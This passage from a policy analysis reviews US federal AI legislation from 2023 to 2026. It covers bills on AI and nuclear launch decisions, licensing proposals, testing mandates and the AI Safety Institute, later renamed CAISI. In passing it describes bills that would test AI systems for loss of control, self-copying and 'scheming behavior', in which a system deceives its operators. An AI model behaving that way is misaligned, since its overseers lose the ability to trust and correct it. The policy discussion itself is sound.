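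The bill uses the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapons system in effect on the date of enactment, so later changes to the directive would not narrow the law.

### Whether existing policy was enough

The main objection was that the bill forbade something the United States had already promised not to do. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every step critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The bill's findings quote this commitment and a similar State Department declaration from February 2023. Daily Dot asked whether the bill was a necessary safeguard, paranoid or futile.

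The sponsors replied that they wanted to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy", as quoted by IFLScience. A new administration can replace the previous one's posture review without a vote in Congress.

Events in 2026 support the sponsors on this point. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited threats from adversaries and lessons from fighting in Iran, and expected the policy to change more often. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the order as a possible sign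 of major change in autonomous warfare policy.

Neither man proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Michael's examples were finding sea mines and intercepting missiles, and the promise about nuclear weapons comes from the posture review, not the directive. But the episode shows how quickly a president can reopen a policy on human involvement in the use of force.

The sponsors also made a weaker, legal argument. The bill states that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians in war. But its findings say a large nuclear war would kill millions, which would be true whether a person or a machine chose the targets. The better argument for human control is that a person may notice a false alarm or refuse to act on one.

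The bill would have enacted only part of existing policy, although news reports such as Engadget's *US lawmakers introduce bill to prevent AI-controlled nuclear launches* said that it would turn that policy into law. The posture review covers actions critical to informing the president's decision, which would include deciding whether a warning of incoming missiles is real, while the bill's funding ban covers only launching and targeting.

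### A system that only recommends a launch

Suppose a system combines radar and satellite data, concludes that missiles are approaching, and recommends a launch against particular targets. An officer has four minutes to accept or reject the advice. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike, but the problem is the same if the president or an adviser is at the screen.

The ban would not have applied. The system can't attack anything without the officer, so it is not an autonomous weapons system under the directive's definition, and whether it is under meaningful human control is irrelevant. The clause on targets doesn't change this, because it covers selecting *or* engaging targets only when done by an autonomous weapons system, which must be able to do both. Software that can only draw up a list of targets therefore falls outside the bill.

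If the same system could also fire by itself, but the military ran it in a mode that waits for the officer's approval, it would be an autonomous weapons system. The legality of using it would then depend on who is in control. The officer controls the time of the launch, because the system waits for approval. The officer's control over the selection of targets is much less clear if the machine chose them and four minutes is too short to check them. The bill sets no minimum time for review and requires no evidence from outside the system. A government lawyer could argue that anyone able to refuse a launch is in control, and nothing in the definition clearly contradicts that.

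The bill also contains a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That wouldn't settle the matter either, because the officer officially makes the decision.

This is a serious gap, because advising is the role that military officials describe for AI. Advisers at U.S. Central Command said in April 2023 that they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options, with humans making the final tactical decisions, according to Kasperowicz, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*. The drafters could have narrowed the gap by requiring independent evidence for any AI launch recommendation, but they could not have closed it, because a missile's flight time limits how long anyone has to think.

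### The bill's fate and Section 1638

The House version, H.R. 2894, had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders cosponsored Markey's Senate version, S. 1394, which had no Republican cosponsors. LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023) shows that the Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023. The House version went to the committees on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. Neither chamber passed the bill, and BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) lists the Senate version as dead from the end of that Congress.

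The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces each year, was the more promising route because Congress almost always passes it. Kasperowicz reported that Lieu offered an amendment on human control of nuclear launches to the fiscal 2024 bill, with support from both parties. The amendment did not produce a ban, but the final act required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Congress would therefore learn of a weaker policy but could not block it.

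Later acts added reporting requirements for autonomous weapons in general. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. As Basumallik and colleagues describe, the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's review process.

Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons directly in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, which became law in December 2024. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a sense of Congress that AI could improve early warning, military planning and the modelling of stockpiled weapons, but calls for particular care. It then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the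 President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy. It doesn't cut off funding, or require or forbid officials to do anything. A president can't withdraw it as easily as a posture review, because only Congress can repeal a statute, but it contains no clear rule for anyone to enforce. It also doesn't cover a system that only recommends a launch, because the "positive human actions" are those that carry out a decision the president has already made, and the recommendation comes before that decision.

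Some supporters described the section as stronger than it is. Encode, a campaign group that says it helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that final authorization would remain firmly under human control. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says Congress directed that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". That phrase was the central term of Markey's bill, but it does not appear in Section 1638. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) correctly calls the section a statement of policy, and links it to an agreement that President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached in Lima that November.

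### The bans proposed in 2026

Senators returned to the idea of a real ban in 2026, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use commercial AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then refused contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under a term like "any lawful use", a company that objected to a nuclear use of its model would need to show that the use was illegal. Section 1638 would give it little help because it states a policy rather than a prohibition.

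Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4113, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), on 17 March. The bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons but not this ban. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Slotkin's office justifies the ban on the grounds that the decision to launch should stay with the commander in chief. But the ban applies to execution, so a system that advised the president to launch would probably be lawful. And because the ban has no exception for systems under human control, it might bar software that merely helped crews carry out a president's order.

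Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on targeting with S. 4656, which would ban the use of AI to target or launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use Of Artificial* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the bill's organising principle as letting AI support but not replace human judgment in the gravest decisions, including nuclear targeting. That principle does little to change the position of the officer with four minutes, because it is hard to tell where support ends and replacement begins.

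The proposal that got furthest came from Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both senior Democrats on defence. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the Secretary of Defense from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. Read broadly, this would cover a system that recommends a launch. But Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), which drew on a memo about the bill, describes a ban on AI "making the decision", which would still allow recommendations.

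Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of the Coons–Reed text into their draft defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. The draft forbids the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it does not ban AI in nuclear targeting, as Gillibrand had proposed and Markey's bill had done in a narrower form. But the draft is broader than Markey's bill in covering any AI, not only autonomous weapons systems.

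The draft stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate on it received a 50–46 vote, short of the 60 votes required. MeriTalk reports that Democrats voted against it, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the overall level of funding. The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons but left it far more discretion than the Senate draft did.

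In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. Negotiators for the two chambers could drop the launch ban from the final text if they prefer the House committee's approach.

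## The Blumenthal–Hawley plan to license AI developers

On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which proposed that companies developing the most advanced AI models should need a licence. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to the law blog Inside Privacy (2023). The framework was a single page of recommendations for Congress to turn into law, not a bill, despite its name.

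### The licence and the other four parts

The page from Senator Blumenthal's office lists licensing first. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit any company seeking a licence. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff and suggested that state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

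The part on legal accountability would let people sue an AI company without waiting for an official to act if a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused some other harm that courts recognise. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Otherwise, a chatbot's developer might claim the provision's protection by arguing that the chatbot's words came from the user's prompt or from other people's writing in the training data. Even without this defence, the injured person would still have to show that the company had broken some legal duty.

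The senators proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would run a public database of incidents. The last part of the plan would give people a right to human review when a company used AI to make an important decision against them, and would set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

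The page lists specific harms such as deepfake pornography and election interference, but it does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, even though witnesses had discussed such dangers with the same subcommittee. A licensing body could have dealt with catastrophic risks under risk management and testing, but only if Congress had written that into the law.

### What the framework left undecided

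A developer could find that its new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus and still qualify for a licence. If it recorded and reported the result and had a complete risk-management programme on paper, it would arguably have met every condition, because the conditions cover the programmes a company maintains rather than what its tests find. The senators presumably wanted the oversight body to refuse a licence in such a case, but the framework contains no grounds for refusal, no list of tests and no passing mark.

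It also leaves open whether a licence would cover a company or a single model, whether a developer would need it before training or only before release, and what would happen to a developer without one. It sets no numerical threshold for "sophisticated". The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy organisation, supported the plan enthusiastically in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) but argued that any bill would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence. It also wanted the thresholds to change as algorithms became more efficient. CSET thought Congress first had to define safety, responsibility and harm, although its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need an agency to license AI software.

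The framework left out the details that companies would have fought over, so a developer could praise licensing at little risk while nobody could tell whether its next model would qualify. Frameworks are supposed to be incomplete, and Blumenthal told the subcommittee that neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" in this one.

### The case for a licence and the objections

Altman had already asked the subcommittee in May to require licences for AI above some threshold of capability. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarises the subcommittee's 12 September hearing on the framework. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework a "strong and positive" step and compared safety brakes for AI to circuit breakers in buildings. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, said that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect,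 and that developers should not release them until they are safe, accurate and reliable. But he described uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction".

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, described audits, assessments and certifications as "half-measures" that let lawmakers believe they have done enough. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. Unlike weaker rules, licensing lets a regulator ask that question, because the regulator can refuse a licence. However, the framework's conditions for a licence consist largely of the measures Hartzog thought insufficient.

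One objection is that licensing protects the companies that already dominate the industry, since they can afford lawyers and testing more easily than a start-up can. The usual reply is to license only the largest models, which start-ups can't afford to train. The Center for AI Policy also proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection. These are good answers for general-purpose models, but they work less well for the framework's high-risk uses, where a small facial-recognition company would need a licence no matter how little compute it used.

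Open-weight developers would fail most conditions that a licensing body might sensibly impose, because they give up control of a model when they publish it. Supporters of licensing reply that this is a reason for the rule, since a regulator should prevent the irreversible release of a dangerous model. People who think the danger is small will see only the lost research and competition, and no redesign of the licence will satisfy them. The framework doesn't mention open weights, though its limits on transferring advanced models to China are hard to reconcile with letting anyone download them.

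The most serious objection in 2023 was that an agency can't judge risks that nobody knows how to test for. The Center for AI Policy drew the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty, arguing that managing the risk can't be optional because companies struggle to predict when new abilities will appear. An agency could also check things that are easier to verify, such as whether a developer protects its weights from theft. But it would still have to decide how to treat models when the evidence was inconclusive, since refusing them all would amount to a moratorium and approving them all would make the licence mostly a formality.

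### A licensing statute written out in full

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a complete draft statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) justified it on the grounds that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk. The draft would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under a head whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Mowshowitz (2024), in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, went through the text section by section and quoted its definitions. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

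| Tier | Initial definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | At least one ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
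| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set deployment rules within 30 months |

The threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the general one in Biden's executive order. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after about 2.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 operations

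Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported much of the draft, thought this threshold too low.

A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each permit application within 60 days, with help from technical evaluators. The applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. For a deployment permit, the panel would consider the applicant's reputation, evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended, the developer's plan for shutting it down, and the risk that it could copy itself or help with biological weapons or hacking. Developers of specialised tools such as weather forecasting software could use a form of less than two pages.

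Even this long draft did not specify what result should lead to a refusal. It listed considerations for scoring an application but left the agency to set the standards. Mowshowitz worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to deploy it, and that officials could use their discretion to shut out newcomers or people they disliked. By his count, an open-weight model would completely fail five of the eight deployment considerations. The draft required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions, but he could not see how an open-weight model in the high-concern tier could pass.

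The plan would make it a felony to train a system after the agency had refused a permit, defy an emergency order or knowingly lie in an application, with prison terms of 10 to 25 years by Mowshowitz's account. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanour, and he pointed out that this gave developers a poor incentive to apply. People harmed by AI could sue under strict liability, so they would not have to prove carelessness, with an exception for honest error.

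The president could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. Extending the emergency would require approval from Congress. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the draft the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe replied on behalf of the Center for AI Policy that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, not six months, as Chilson had claimed.

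Chilson's objection to the agency's power to write rules was stronger. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could change one important threshold or consequence by 20% and reissue it, and it would legally count as a new rule. Mowshowitz agreed that this provision should be removed. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a broader constitutional objection, calling the permits a system of "prior restraint", the legal term for a government ban on expression before publication. His argument depends on the courts treating the training or release of a model as speech.

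The draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy later published another model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, as a resource for lawmakers and industry.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley did not introduce the framework as a bill in that Congress, which passed no licensing law. A New York legislator proposed a state licensing law in October 2023, and Senator Romney's bill of December 2024 would have let federal officials block the release of an AI system.

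On 29 September 2025, the two senators introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It drops the independent licensing body and gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably excludes GPT-4, the framework's example. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

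Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The duty would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and publishing its weights would count as deployment. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit.

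The tests would check for the dangers that the 2023 framework had left out, including use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people running it. The department's red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. The definition of loss of control is much too loose, since it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", such as a chatbot writing four paragraphs when its operator asked for three.

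The bill bans deployment only if the developer has not cooperated, and it gives the department no power to reject a model that performs dangerously in tests. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, describes a requirement to submit systems for testing before deployment, but the bill does not clearly require the department to finish testing before release. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding and no actual regulatory oversight, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because companies would have to supply information or pay the fine.

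The bill still includes licensing, but only as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Building the tests before the licensing system reasonably answers the complaint that an agency can't judge AI systems without a way to test them. But in the meantime, a developer could legally release a model even if the department had found it dangerous.

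The bill has not advanced. The latest action listed in Legisletter's tracker entry, *S. 2938* (2025), is its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. One title of a broader draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office has section headings that closely match those of S. 2938. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

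S. 2938 also had competition from a separate bill that Senate leaders were discussing, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing a way for the government to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters thought that bill was unlikely to become law because Trump had indicated that he considered existing powers sufficient.

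The federal government may already exercise some of this power in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier AI releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face something close to a licensing system, but without the published standards or appeals that a statute could provide.

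Hawley had turned to liability by the end of September. He announced plans for a bill that would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly and users liable for deploying agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also rejected proposals to let AI companies help write their industry's rules. S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

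## Federal bills for standards, self-certification and a testing institute

Three bipartisan bills on AI testing got through committee in 2024, further than the biosecurity bills, the nuclear launch bill or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework went in that Congress. They were also much less demanding than a licensing requirement. One would have made companies that use AI in sensitive settings assess the risks and certify that they met federal standards. The other two would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department.

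### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3312 on 15 November 2023, with three more senators from each party. A statement in the sponsors' announcement, Vote Smart's *Klobuchar, Thune, Commerce Committee Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), promised "risk-based guardrails, transparency requirements and corporate accountability". The Senate Commerce Committee approved a rewritten version on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), includes both versions.

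The bill classifies AI systems by what people use them for. In the committee's version, the two classes are:

- high-impact systems, which make decisions, or largely replace human judgment, about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance;
- critical-impact systems, which do the same, or help people make the decisions, in collecting or analysing biometric data without consent, directly managing critical infrastructure such as energy or water, or criminal justice.

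To qualify, a system in either class must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's legal rights. The bill exempts systems that only the Pentagon or an intelligence agency uses.

The original definition of significant risk required "a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk of harm", so a failure that could black out a whole region would not have counted if it was unlikely. The committee changed the definition so that a risk of severe harm was enough.

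Even the corrected bill would have missed most of the dangers that had alarmed legislators in 2023. It has no compute threshold and no criteria based on what a model can do. A chatbot that could guide someone through making a pathogen would have been in neither class, because helping a criminal isn't one of the listed uses. The provision closest to addressing loss of control tells NIST to work on detecting and reducing "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. Otherwise the bill follows the approach IBM had recommended to the Senate.

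### Assessment, certification and fines

Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, and not on the developer of the underlying model. Deployers of high-impact systems would have had to send the Commerce Secretary a report before deployment and every year afterwards. Critical-impact systems had heavier requirements. Suppose a water company adapts a general-purpose model to run a treatment plant, where a mistake could poison its customers. The committee's version would have worked like this:

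1. The model's developer gives the water company the information it needs, including an overview of the training data, the foreseeable risks and a list of prohibited uses.
2. At least 30 days before switching the system on, the company assesses the risks. It documents its policies, the system's abilities, its methods of measuring risk and the resources it devotes to managing it.
3. Within 90 days of finishing, the company sends the Secretary a report outlining the assessment.
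4. The company updates the assessment at least every two years.

If the company finished its assessment on the last permitted day, the report could arrive 60 days after the system went live. The Secretary could ask for more information but could not block the system because of the report or the answers. The company could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which might include unflattering test results. It would also decide how much risk management it needed based on its own "risk tolerance".

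Certification would have come later. The Secretary would have had a year from enactment to produce a three-year plan, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and other groups. The Secretary could have issued standards for testing and evaluation only after completing the plan and taking public comment, and a standard would normally have taken effect six months to a year later.

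Each deployer of a critical-impact system would then certify to the Secretary that the system met the standards. No official or independent laboratory had to check first, but the company could not issue a certificate that it would have known, with reasonable care, was materially false. The committee dropped the word "self" from the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance" but kept the arrangement. It also gave the Secretary power to investigate.

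American car makers also certify their own vehicles. That works reasonably well because the federal crash standards are objective, and the regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. S. 3312 also called for objective standards, but someone still had to develop them, and the Secretary could not enforce the certification rules until the standards existed.

A company that broke the rules would first have received a notice and an order to fix the problem. If it did too little, the Secretary could have fined it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product involved, whichever was greater, for each violation. The Secretary could have banned a company from deploying a system only if the company had broken the law intentionally, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a breach of the certification rules. A company that found a serious danger, reported it and met the existing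 standards could still have legally deployed the system.

### Two bills for a testing institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of Biden's executive order, and placed it inside NIST. No statute mentioned it, so any later Commerce Secretary could rename, redirect or close it.

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, tried to change that with S. 4178 in April 2024. The bill had nine sponsors by the time it left committee, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, according to the official U.S. Congress record. The April text, in AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), called for the institute to arrange regular evaluations of what models could do, study how fine-tuning changed them, and develop ways to track harmful incidents.

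The committee cut much of this when it approved the bill on 31 July. The reported text, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), gives the institute the mission of helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". The institute could still assess AI systems, but only using information that was public or that companies had provided voluntarily.

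The Commerce and Energy departments would jointly run a separate programme to test for the worst dangers. It would set up testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests, and give priority to cyberattacks by autonomous systems, software vulnerabilities and CBRN threats. The officials in charge would also have to consider how their tests applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Energy Department's national laboratories could host classified testbeds, which would be useful for nuclear questions because much of the information testers need is secret. Developers would have "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models there, and the bill did not require them to disclose anything.

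Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 9497, on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu and the senior members of both parties on the House Science Committee. U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) leaves "safety" out of the new body's name, though safety is among its purposes. The table compares the House text with the Senate committee's version.

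| | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days after enactment | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Testing | Assessment and support for red-teaming, plus testbeds for cyber and CBRN dangers | Optional evaluations, and a duty to assess scenarios that threaten economic or national security |
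| Companies' duty to take part | None | None |
| Information from companies | Confidential material stays with the institute and the company | No agency may use it to regulate that company |
| Special hires of technical experts | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Money | No set amount | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Expiry | Testbeds end after seven years | Centre ends after six years |

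The most important difference is in the row on information. If a developer showed the House bill's centre that its model could help with a chemical weapon, no federal or state agency could use that information to regulate the developer. The argument for the rule is that companies will be more open with a laboratory than with an inspector. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, called the rule "highly risky" in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) because it would apply even when the information required urgent action.

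The group also found that, under the Senate bill, institute staff might have been unable to warn the Defense Department about something they had learned from a company's confidential material. The company decided what was confidential, and only the institute could see that material. The institute's own test results might have been exempt, since the restriction covered only what the company had supplied, but the bill doesn't make this clear.

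The Future of Life Institute thought that voluntary cooperation would hold back both bodies and that neither bill was clear enough in allowing the government to run its own tests. It also complained that 15 or even 30 staff were far too few. That is too pessimistic, because the figures limit only the experts NIST may hire outside the normal process.

### Support in committee and failure in December

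The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote, with amendments, two days after its introduction, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from both sides of the argument over regulation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the Center for AI Policy, which wanted developers to need permits. The companies would get government testing expertise and a say in American standards without any new obligation. Supporters of stricter rules could see the centre as the source of the necessary tests.

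The bills also advanced because their sponsors included committee chairs. Cantwell controlled her committee's agenda, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, an original sponsor of the House bill, chaired the House Science Committee.

Opposition was more visible in the Senate. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, attached amendments that had little to do with testing. The Future of Life Institute describes one that would have made the president forbid agencies to promote certain ideas about AI, such as the idea that developers should design it to be equitable. Another would have required annual audits of temporary fellows and contractors, on whom a new technical body would probably have relied. An amendment from Ted Budd would have kept China out of the bill's international alliances until the US Trade Representative reported that China was meeting its trade commitments.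 Judging by these amendments, Republicans seem to have worried about how the Biden administration would use the institute and whom it would work with.

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), twenty weeks after her committee had approved it. She reported S. 3312 the same day. CBO's cost estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), is also dated 18 December.

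That left 16 days. A Senate bill can pass that quickly if no senator objects or if negotiators attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, but neither happened. The annual defence act became law that month without the institute in it. Republicans also had a reason to wait, since Trump had just won on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. All three bills lapsed on 3 January 2025. Thune became majority leader that day, and Cruz took over the Commerce Committee.

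### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute lasted longer than the bills and Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Congress had never passed a law creating the institute, so he could make these changes without its approval.

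Its main work still depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and each let the institute test a new model before release that autumn. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions are valuable because they let testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan. The terms of access can therefore change with the administration.

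The other weakness is funding. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Obernolte said in January 2026 that CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year. That is ten times what his own bill had offered in 2024. A supporter quoted by the office of Senator Todd Young said that Britain's equivalent had ten times the staff and ten times the funding. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings 2026), a post on a company blog, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at $55 million. That figure probably includes NIST's other work on AI, because the British comparison would otherwise imply that Britain's institute has $550 million a year, far more than it does.

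Members of Congress have kept trying to write CAISI into law. S. 3952, a new version of the Cantwell–Young bill, has a table of contents that closely resembles the old one (U.S. Congress). In the House, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress) has a part on the centre, and H.R. 9363 followed on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* reuses "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability" as a section heading. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9363 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) shows the bill in committee. A House Science Committee draft (2026), dated two days before the bill's introduction, provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers of frontier systems.

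Until one of these bills passes, CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce Secretary. The National Security Agency also has its own role in this field under Trump's executive order of June 2026.

### Whether measurement should come first

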